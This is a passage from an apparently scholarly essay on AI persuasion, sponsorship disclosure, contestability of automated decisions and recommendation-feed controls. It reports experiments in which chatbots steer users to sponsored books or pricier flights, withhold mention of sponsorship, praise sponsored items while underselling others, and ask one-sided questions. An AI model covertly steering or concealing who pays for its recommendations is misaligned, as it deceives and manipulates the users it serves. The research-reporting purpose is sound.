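| Persuading chatbot, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
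| Persuading chatbot, concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

The warning and label lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that they had no effect, because Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points and ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave sponsored books far more popular than they were with the neutral chatbot.

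The transcripts suggest why the label had so little effect. The chatbot praised sponsored books and described the others flatly or with added caveats. Conversations with more of this faint praise were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, and the association was stronger than for praise tailored to the reader. The models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. A label on the promoted book doesn't reveal that the chatbot undersold the other four. In some labelled conversations, the model even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

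Concealment made the steering harder to detect but also less effective, because the chatbot toned down its tactics to avoid notice. A seller interested only in sales would therefore do better to persuade openly, with a label, than in secret. Bovens had expected nudges to work better in secret. If sellers do better with a label, a labelling rule might cost them very little.

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book in the first choice, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. This seems too strong. Most people preferred a dollar to their book, though books in the catalogue averaged $7.40, so they may not have cared much which one they had picked. The catalogue also came from lists of the best books of recent decades, so a sponsored title was seldom a bad choice. The result might be different for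 a loan or a laptop.

After debriefing, the share of participants who kept their book fell by 5 points from about a third, which amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

### Whether assistants mention their sponsors

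Salvi and colleagues ordered their chatbots to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with instructions from a fictional travel company that only encouraged them to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheaper one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose requests suggested that they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

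In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They told no detectable lies about fares, flight times or stopovers. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, at 28%, but it almost never mentioned sponsorship in the second. So a model can be fairly good at protecting a user's money without telling her who is paying for the recommendation. A company that wants its users to know about sponsorship would do better to build the label into the interface than to rely on the model to mention it.

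*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the test on ten open-source models, with similar results. By then, companies already faced such conflicts of interest. Google had extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI had begun a pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026. The tests don't show how either company's advertisements work, and newer models have replaced the ones Wu and colleagues used. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), only two found advertisements in chatbot answers acceptable, and some feared that they wouldn't notice hidden ones.

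### Which disclosures change minds

The most common label tells people only that they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

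The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. AI labels can have mixed effects in other settings. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, discusses a field trial by Choi and colleagues on a car-sales platform, in which labelling summaries of reviews as AI-written raised early engagement but lowered later purchases. He questions the statistics because the trial compared many versions of the summaries.

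A general warning may help people resist a chatbot's persuasion, even without details of its instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that developers or users can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots' answers may be selective. The warning cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, though they could presumably work that out from its first few messages.

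Warnings about flattery seem to be less useful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but they were no less sure they had been right and no more willing to make amends. The estimates allow for a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer a false sense of protection.

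The content of the disclosures doesn't fully explain these differences. Salvi and colleagues also told shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain products. If that warning had halved the persuasive effect, as the political warnings did, the share choosing sponsored books would have fallen by about 17 points, a larger drop than is consistent with their data.

The opinion a person can fall back on may matter more. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can return to the opinion she held ten minutes earlier. A shopper choosing among five unfamiliar books has no such opinion, and Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up. Someone who discounts a chatbot's flattery still has her own view of the quarrel, which the chatbot endorsed. The advance directives fit this pattern too, since the defaults changed people's choices about particular treatments but not the overall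 goals they already felt sure of.

This is a conjecture, and one result counts against it, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues' biased writing assistant shifted opinions on familiar issues despite warnings.

### Tailored arguments and one-sided questions

People can also recognise an influence without anyone disclosing it. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their age, income and household. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more, but they rated it no more or less trustworthy, intelligent or correct than the others did.

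Participants reported this after re-ranking the stocks, so some may have noticed the tailoring too late to allow for it. Changing one's mind in response to a tailored argument can also be reasonable, since someone who will retire in three years should think about risk differently from someone who is twenty-five. But the AI would have used the same retirement date to argue for any of the six possible rankings. Participants could see which ranking the AI favoured, but they didn't know that the researchers had chosen that ranking without regard to participants' circumstances. Telling them only that the advice was personalised might have made it seem better suited to them than it was.

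A sponsor can also influence a recommendation through the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. One AI model asked a question about the shopper's preferences, and a separate program recommended a product without access to the sponsor's identity. When the first model had neutral instructions, shoppers got the sponsored product 40% of the time. A mild instruction that mentioned the platform's commercial interest did not change that figure. An explicit instruction to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's raised it to 70%.

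In one of Li's examples, an assistant helps shoppers choose between two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better in another respect, and their battery life is equal. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper cares most about comfort. Another cares most about pair A's advantage but prefers comfort to battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort" and get pair B, which is wrong for the second shopper.

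The company could honestly tell Ana that its recommender has no information about sponsors. But when its assistant asked whether she had a calorie target, she had no way to know what else it might have asked, and an auditor who read the conversation couldn't tell whether she had been served well. In all 20 of the one-sided cases that Li sampled, an AI judge rated the recommendation as consistent with the conversation. When Li had the judge assess the assistant's question separately, it flagged the omission every time. The results show that a disclosure about the recommendation can be true and still miss the influence, but not how often real companies influence shoppers this way, because the shoppers and their preferences are invented.

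### Consent or failed protection

If a company discloses an influence and people choose exactly as they did before, their unchanged choices alone don't show that they consented, as a defender of the company might argue, or that the disclosure failed to protect them, as a critic might.

People consent to an influence only if they understand what they have been told and can easily refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues' participants nearly meet both conditions, since they got a plain-language explanation of the defaults and then a blank second form. Those who kept their first answers also pass Christman's test, because they knew how their preference had arisen and didn't reject it. Even so, each person's first form was assigned at random, so the remaining 11-point gap means that roughly one answer in nine depended on that form. Perhaps many people had no settled view about dialysis and were content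 with the first answer they had given, in which case the preference would be new but still their own.

The case for consent is much weaker for the bookshop. Most people in the labelled group couldn't identify what the chatbot had promoted, and someone who hasn't understood what a chatbot is doing can't consent to it. (Some may have seen the labels but not thought of sponsorship as bias, which would make detection look worse than it was.)

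If a sponsored novel suits a reader, it makes sense for her to read the label and choose it anyway, so the critic shouldn't assume that better-informed people would have chosen differently. A large fall in persuasion isn't always a success either, because a warning could make people discount good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say researchers still need to find out how warnings affect beneficial persuasion.

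A better experiment would vary how well the sponsored product suits the person. If disclosure helps people judge for themselves, they should reject more unsuitable products and keep choosing suitable ones. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random without measuring how well each book suited the reader, so their results can't show whether the label had this effect.

### Whether autonomy requires disclosure

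Disclosure isn't enough to make a person autonomous. Someone may know exactly how an app keeps her scrolling and still be unable to stop, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She may also have no practical way to avoid an influence she understands, if leaving the service means losing touch with her friends. Since open influence can be manipulative too, disclosure doesn't settle whether the company has wronged her.

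It is less obvious whether autonomy requires disclosure. Nobody told Settled Ana how her feed worked, yet on Christman's account her desire to diet is her own, because his test is how she would react to the record if she saw it, even if nobody ever shows it to her. People also get many of their tastes from parents and friends who never explained what they were doing.

But without the record, Ana can't find out whether she is Settled Ana or Recoiling Ana. This matters more on Dworkin's later account, where autonomy is a capacity for reflection. A company that hides how it encouraged a desire makes that reflection harder, even for someone who would have kept the desire.

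This supports a right to see the record more than a duty to show it to everyone. Bovens asked only that people be able to unmask a manipulation if they wish to. If Ana never opens the record, she is no worse off because it exists, but if she asks for it and the company refuses, she can't check. Someone who suspects nothing won't ask, though, so a company should volunteer facts that users have no reason to suspect, such as a payment from an airline.

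Bruns and colleagues call for a clearer definition of the transparency that autonomy requires. What a person needs to know probably depends on what they are trying to do. Someone deciding how far to trust a hotel recommendation needs to know who paid for it. Farah, who thought her feed had detected a conservative streak in her, needed to know that it might be responding to her neighbourhood. Ana would have learned most from seeing how her feed had changed since January.

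### Disclosure to auditors and rivals

Few users would read a full record of how a system influenced them, and many ignore even a one-word label. Disclosure can still help them if other people use it. Hardly any X users will read its ranking code, but Bekavac and Mayer were able to audit it because X published it. If travel assistants had to name the airlines that paid them, a rival assistant could advertise that it took no payments from airlines, and a journalist could compare the assistants' fares.

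Public disapproval may also restrain companies. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, although the chatbot still moved their attitudes by 6.3 points on average. A campaign that expects this reaction has a reason to write instructions it would be willing to publish.

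This defence of disclosure holds only if the information is accurate and somebody has the power to act on it. Companies normally write their own disclosures, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think statements of purpose should be binding and open to audit. Otherwise a label may mainly protect the company, which can answer any complaint by saying it warned the customer. Lawmakers who require only an AI label risk encouraging this.

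Auditors also need to see more than what appears on a user's screen. To find out whether a sponsor had influenced an assistant's questions, they could run the assistant twice with the same shopper but a different sponsor, then compare the questions. Li could do this because he controlled the sponsorship. An outside auditor would need the company's permission or a legal right of access.

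## Contestability: challenging a decision and challenging an influence

An auditor who discovers that a sponsor has influenced an assistant's questions can't necessarily make the company stop. That takes someone with the power to review what the system did and change it. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to get such a review.

Companies offer explanations, recourse and human oversight, which resemble contestability but aren't the same. A bank can explain a loan refusal clearly and still decline to reconsider it. It might also offer what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on what the applicant can change about herself to get a different decision, such as paying off her credit card. Recourse helps someone who can't yet afford the loan, but both sides have to assume that the system is correct. If the bank has confused the applicant with another customer,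 she shouldn't have to change anything. With human oversight, an employee can check a system's decisions for years without hearing from anyone they affect.

Ana can mark food videos as "not interested" and may see fewer of them afterward, but the setting doesn't require anyone to justify the videos she has already been shown. If she leaves the service, she loses touch with friends there, and the company can treat the next user the same way.

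### An appeal, or a way of running a system

Researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it narrowly, as giving a person information on which she can base a demand to revoke a decision. Contestability in this sense concerns one past decision about one person. They treat whether an organisation should use the system at all as a separate question, called justification, which the organisation has to answer.

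In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the government that discussed contestability or related ideas such as redress. Most treated it as an appeal after a decision, and most suggested using the complaints offices, ombudsmen and courts that already deal with human decisions. Most of the submissions came from academics and businesses, so they are weaker evidence of what people subject to these decisions want.

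In other research, people contest a system while it is in use. Hirsch and colleagues (2017), who worked on software that evaluates psychotherapists, wanted therapists to be able to correct its errors and record their disagreement, in case anyone used its ratings as a crude measure of performance. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes this kind of design, which is for experts who work with a system, from design for the people a system judges. Those people may have no reason to interact with the system, but they need enough information to appeal and an appeal process that works. Hirsch's therapists belonged to both groups, because they used the software and were evaluated by it.

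Marco Almada goes further in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). He wants a representative sample of the people affected to help design a system, so that they can spot problems before it makes any decisions. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses the broadest definition, under which a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life and gives the people it affects a procedure for arguing with the people who control it. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) also argues that a right to contest is more than a right to human intervention.

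Alfrink and colleagues' case study of parking enforcement in Amsterdam shows how the narrow and broad views of contestability differ in practice. Cars with cameras scan number plates. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, an employee checks four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows her the photographs. This process is a good example of contestability in the narrow sense. But the city also uses the cars to look for stolen vehicles and is considering using them to help tax outdoor advertising. A driver can't dispute either use by appealing her fine. On the broad view, residents should have some way to dispute these uses.

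The narrow definition is easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether an appeal process exists and whether it ever changes a decision. The broad definition can expand until it covers everything good about a system. But the narrow definition applies only when there is a decision to challenge, and Ana would find it hard to point to one.

### A refused loan

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways in which a decision can be correct. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The normatively correct decision, d*, is the one it would make if it could see the future, so d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if she won't. Since the bank can't know y in advance, it chooses a threshold τ, and the epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true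 probability that someone with her characteristics x will repay.

The bank doesn't know that probability either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her characteristics, x̃, which may contain mistakes. So it lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Rosa, a hypothetical loan applicant, has a 70% chance of repaying, given her characteristics. The bank's threshold is 50%, but its model estimates her chance at 40%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect. If she is going to lose her job and default, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck.

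"Normatively" here refers only to the bank's own aims. Rosa might think the bank should lend to riskier people, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. They want grounds that show the bank has failed by its own standard, because it can't dismiss those as a difference of values. They think this matters because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

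### Errors somewhere nearby

The usual way to explain a refusal is with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. The model rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. It is odd that asking for more money would help, which might suggest that the refusal was wrong but does not prove it.

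If the two applications deserve the same decision, the model has certainly made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake could be the acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a simplified model, which works as follows in the case of a loan. Each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying. The bank's faulty model estimates that chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. Ben and Carla are two applicants:

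| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Bank's estimate | Bank's decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben with a slightly higher score | 26% | 52% | Lend | Refuse |
| Carla | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Lend |
| Carla with a slightly lower score | 74% | 52% | Lend | Lend |

Ben and Carla can each show that they would have got the loan if their score had differed by 0.06. The bank was wrong to refuse Carla but right to refuse Ben, and its mistake in his case is that it would lend to someone almost like him. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation, even combined with a sound intuition that similar people should get similar decisions, shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar. They reach similar conclusions about two other popular explanation methods, LIME and Anchors. Nearly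 every model makes some errors, so a bank can admit to one without having reason to reverse a particular decision.

(The model trained on German records has a more basic fault. It was right about 68% of the applicants in its test, but 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so a bank would have done slightly better by lending to everyone.)

### Stronger grounds

Rosa has a better case if she can show that the bank's information about her is wrong. Suppose her file includes an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants run a limited number of alternative details through the model. If Rosa removes the debt and the estimate rises from 40% to 65%, the bank has to lend to her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. For a mortgage applicant whose file is out of date, Huang and Grote make the simpler suggestion of showing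 her the file. A counterfactual explanation might mention her savings without revealing the mistake about her debts.

Rosa could also ask whether other equally accurate models would have refused her. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, so models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains a hundred such models, and 60 refuse Rosa while 40 accept her. If lending to her is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, this chance is at least the smaller of the two shares.

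They count this kind of disagreement among the grounds for reversing a decision, which seems too strong. The 40% describes how the bank chooses a model, not the probability that this refusal was a mistake. If refusing Rosa was correct, the bank happened to pick one of the 60 models that classified her correctly. The disagreement does show that an arbitrary choice settled her application, which is a good reason for a person to review it.

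Her last option is to bring evidence that the bank never asked for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The refusal may have been reasonable given what the bank considered but unreasonable once it sees the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence would not, on average, lead a lender with perfect estimates to make more wrong decisions.

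If we simply count wrong decisions, that result holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and lends to 100 people who each have a 92% chance. About 8 of those decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that 50 of the people have a 99% chance and 50 have an 85% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and makes about 43 wrong decisions. The evidence still helps the bank, which considers a default much worse than a lost customer, but it doesn't help most of the people the bank refuses.

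In practice, the bank probably has no model that can take account of Rosa's contract, so she has to persuade an employee that it makes enough of a difference.

### What counterfactual explanations can still do

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, but they find more use for them, partly because they think contestability requires only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn a decision.

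They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave to others. Suppose a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same. He can object that his race made a difference without showing that the model misjudged his ability. The two papers are compatible because a counterfactual explanation can be direct evidence that a system relied on something it shouldn't have, even though it is weak evidence that the system's prediction was wrong.

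The applicant still needs the right explanation, because many are true at once. An employer who would rather not mention race can tell him that he needed one more internship. Changing one characteristic at a time can also miss the reason for a rejection, since another applicant might have succeeded as a white man but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. Five characteristics that an employer shouldn't consider make 31 combinations to test.

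Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own questions to a model. They would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They also want case workers to help people choose what to ask. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. To see that the model's pattern doesn't apply to him, he would need to know about diet, anaemia and his own condition, and realise they are connected.

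### Contesting an influence

Ana's complaint doesn't fit these definitions. Her feed showed her each clip because she was likely to finish it, and she usually did. By the company's own standard, most of its decisions about her were correct, both normatively and epistemically. If contesting means holding a company to its own aims, she has almost nothing to contest. She has to object to the aim itself, which Huang and Grote would class as a question of justification. A user can contest an influence on her preferences only if contestability covers how a company runs a system, as Alfrink and colleagues think it should.

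It is also unclear when Ana should complain, and about what. Rosa received a refusal, and a driver in Amsterdam receives a fine with photographs, but Ana has no single decision to challenge. At an hour a day, her feed might have shown her more than 125,000 videos in a year, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute's estimate for TikTok, and no one video put her on a diet. Nobody told her in April that her feed had changed direction, so even a long appeal deadline could have passed before she knew there was anything to appeal.

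Part of the assistant's influence on Ana is easier to challenge, because the assistant saved her calorie target and used it months later to choose a restaurant. The saved target is like the debt in Rosa's file. Ana can say it is out of date, have it deleted, and ask which other suggestions depended on it. The original question would be harder to contest. It was reasonable to ask, and it changed what she thought about only because she took it up.

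With a loan, there is at least a fact about whether the applicant will repay, but it is much less clear what would make an influence on Ana an error. As in Bob's case, if we judge the feed by her January preferences, even a welcome change counts against it, but if we judge it by her December preferences, we excuse any change that succeeded.

A reviewer could instead examine how the company influenced Ana, including whether it checked how its feed was affecting people's habits, whether it told her, and whether she could have refused without leaving. This standard fits Klenk's view that manipulation consists in indifference to a person's reasons, and no one has to decide which month's preferences are really Ana's. It seems the most workable of the three, although it would excuse a company that checked and disclosed an influence that still left people worse off.

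Rosa clearly wants the loan, but Ana's judgement about whether to complain may itself be a product of the influence. Settled Ana has no complaint. Recoiling Ana would have one if she saw the record, but she hasn't seen it. Sheltered Ana wouldn't mind if she saw it. A company that receives few complaints about its feed therefore can't conclude that the feed is harmless, because an influence that changes people's standards as well as their tastes may produce fewer complaints than one that changes only their tastes. Some complaints may also be unjustified, because people can blame a feed for habits they would have formed anyway.

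Ana's sister might complain on her behalf. If that complaint alone could change Ana's feed, her sister would be deciding what Ana ought to want. Huang and Grote distinguish between starting a review and overturning a decision. If we apply that distinction here, a relative's complaint could be enough to make a company investigate what happens to people who start with workout clips, but not enough to change what Ana sees without her agreement.

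### What Ana would need

Ana would first need a log of what the feed showed her and why. A list of 125,000 videos would be useless to her, so she would need a summary by month and subject, with the full record available to a reviewer. For each selection, the full record should include the predictions and the weights used that day. X changed its weights in August 2026, and nobody could reconstruct an earlier ranking from the new ones. The log would also be an intimate record of her interests, and the longer the company kept it for possible appeals, the more harm a leak could do.

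She would also need a comparison with a feed that hadn't influenced her. No feed is neutral, but the company could compare her actual feed with what an algorithm would have shown her using only her data from January. It could also compare her feed with the newest posts from the accounts she followed in January, rather than those she follows now, because the algorithm may have changed whom she follows, as it did in the experiment on X.

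Such a comparison could show that the algorithm greatly increased the number of food videos, but not what Ana would have wanted otherwise, since nobody can run her year again. The company could learn more by giving some randomly chosen users an unpersonalised feed for a year and comparing them with everyone else. That would show how personalisation affects people on average, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether it had affected Ana.

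Freiesleben and colleagues' test for equally good models might also help. If equally accurate recommenders would have led Ana, as she was in January, in different directions, one towards food, another towards running and a third towards chess, then an arbitrary choice by engineers helped to determine how she now lives. But to find out, the company would have to simulate her reactions to videos she never saw.

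The reviewer needs real power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that platforms govern people when they rank speech and allocate attention, and that those people should be able to get "a credible second look". He wants impartial reviewers with guaranteed access to the records they need, short published deadlines, remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it, and a public register of appeals and the changes they led to. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends considering a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence when assessing how far they are really involved in an automated decision. A customer service agent who can only clear Ana's viewing history would not have enough authority. A reviewer with enough authority could order the company to restore the list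 of accounts she followed in January, or to change how it ranks videos about dieting for everyone.

Abiri warns that an appeal process can be just for show. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which resembles a court and publishes reasoned opinions on the company's content moderation. According to research he cites, prominent bodies of this kind have improved transparency, but relying on the companies that authorise them can limit their independence, their access to data and the effect of their rulings.

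A complaint about influence is usually stronger when a group makes it. Ana's tastes could have changed for many reasons, but if thousands of people who began with workout clips ended up with feeds full of dieting, and similar people on another feed didn't, the ranking is the likely cause. A group can also object to the company's methods without each member having to prove that her present desires aren't her own. The group may get the ranking changed for future users and still do little for Ana, who can't get back the dinners she missed even if the company refunds her money.

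### How challenges turn out

Reviews of feeds like this are hypothetical, so the closest evidence comes from disputes over social media companies' decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 users who had experienced content moderation, 230 of whom had appealed. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal or never got an answer, and some platforms had no appeals process. These users were challenging a specific act they knew about, which should be easier than challenging a feed's influence.

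*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Companies and governments often denied responsibility or harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the algorithm, withheld information, or made small and late concessions. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline told the customer that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

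Challenges succeeded quickly when the harm was immediate, its source was obvious and an alternative was available. In 2020 British students got the government to abandon an algorithm that had set their exam grades earlier that year and use teachers' assessments instead. Harms that build up slowly or have many contributors seem harder to contest. An American case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, remained unresolved, partly because responsibility was spread out. Ana's situation is more like the Workday case.

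Of the cases Pi and colleagues discuss, the closest to Ana's concerns Character.AI, whose chatbots were the subject of lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Public-interest groups coordinated several of these suits, and after scrutiny from the press and regulators, the company restricted minors' chats before any court had decided an individual case. Collective pressure can therefore change a service before anyone has won a remedy. But the alleged harms were much more serious than a diet that leaves Ana in good health, so she would struggle to attract the same attention.

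People also did better in some cases when they complained about the process. Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. The people whose budgets it had cut argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a replacement for the formula. Ana, too, would find it easier to prove that a company gave her no record and no way to object than to prove that her desire to diet isn't hers. But Idaho still hadn't fully made the change by 2026, so a successful challenge may need years of further pressure.

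Pi and colleagues chose cases that were publicly visible and varied, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed. It probably leaves out most of the people who complained once, heard nothing and gave up.

### Who does the work

The main objection to relying on contestability is that it leaves the work of challenging a system to the people harmed by it. They may have little money, time or knowledge of how the system operates, while the organisation running it has lawyers and all the records.

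Lyons and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically sent people demands for money. The scheme pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they did. People could appeal to a tribunal, which cancelled some of the debts, but this left everyone else in the same position, including the many people who never appealed. The scheme ran for four years, and the government did not concede that it was unlawful until after a class action. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has found that governments even cite their appeal processes as a reason not to reform a system.

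The objection is even stronger for feeds. A person wrongly told they owe a debt has a letter saying so and a reason to be angry, whereas someone whose tastes have changed may have neither. If companies waited for complaints, they would hear mostly from users who had time to study their viewing history and were detached enough from the feed to dislike what they found.

Other people can do some of the work of contesting. In Amsterdam, an outside service contests parking fines for drivers for free. Consumer groups could contest feeds in a similar way if companies had to give them the logs of users who agreed, and Huang and Grote's case workers could help individuals. Lyons and colleagues see contestability as a last line of defence, and recommend that organisations consult the people affected while designing a system and that independent bodies monitor it afterwards. A company could follow that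 advice by testing, before anyone objects, how its feed changes people.

The objection is a reason not to rely on complaints alone, but it doesn't show that companies should ignore them. Auditors can find patterns only in what a company records. The company has no record of the birthday dinners Ana turned down, and an auditor who saw a healthy woman finishing videos she liked would have no reason to look further. If Ana or her sister could report the missed dinners and get an answer, the company would learn something its measurements had missed.

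## Designs that give users control or help them reflect

Ana might not need a reviewer to change her feed if she could change it herself. Companies and researchers have built controls that let users adjust ranking, recommenders that learn from what users say they want, and assistants that encourage people to think before they act. Users also have a few tools that work without the companies' help.

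### Controls over ranking

The simplest control is a "Not interested" button. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they used one, more than mentioned any other form of explicit feedback.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not interested" button using automated accounts that watched cooking videos. They copied one account's viewing history to several others, then had the copies react differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history. The button therefore outweighed a full viewing. But users can reach it only by pressing and holding a video or opening the Share menu, and may not know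 it exists.

Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the experiment five times for each of three topics. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The table gives the number of runs in which TikTok then showed them significantly more of the topic than it showed accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Accounts that had skipped the videos | Accounts that had used "Not interested" |
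|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A user who starts watching again may have changed her mind, and a feed that ignored this would keep following her old preferences. But if Ana rejects dieting videos in the afternoon, watching a few at midnight may undo her request. Real users also have more interests than these accounts did, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits reproduce poorly and soon become outdated.

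TikTok also lets users refresh their feed. The audit didn't test refreshing, but the effect might not last long. After new accounts searched for cooking and watched 25 of the results, 44.5% of the next 200 videos in their feeds were about cooking.

Other controls let people edit the system's list of their interests. Instagram began testing one in October 2025 and later extended it to the main feed, according to Social Media Today. Facebook added a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests in October 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. On Threads, a user can change her feed for three days by publishing a request that begins "Dear Algo", according to The Indian Express's *No more menu diving*.

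*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how a control of this kind works at Meta. A language model turns a user's requests into a written profile of what she wants more or less of. A smaller model scores how well each candidate post fits the profile, and the system drops posts below a cut-off. It ranks the rest by αa + (1 − α)e, where a is the profile score, e is the usual prediction of engagement, and α is a weight chosen by the company.

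Suppose Ana asks for swimming videos and says nothing about dieting. A swimming clip has a profile score of 0.8 and an engagement score of 0.4, while a dieting clip scores 0 and 0.9. If α is 0.3, the dieting clip ranks first, by 0.63 to 0.52. If α is 0.5, the swimming clip ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.45. Meta sets α, so it decides how much Ana's request counts.

Xu and colleagues tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. People dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer. The test covered only one-tap feedback options tailored to each post, so it doesn't show how effective written requests are. Another group, which got the tailored options without the re-ranking, clicked more, but their dismissals and dislikes didn't fall significantly. People will therefore use a control that barely changes what they see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few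 users give any feedback, and that the others mostly get the ordinary ranking.

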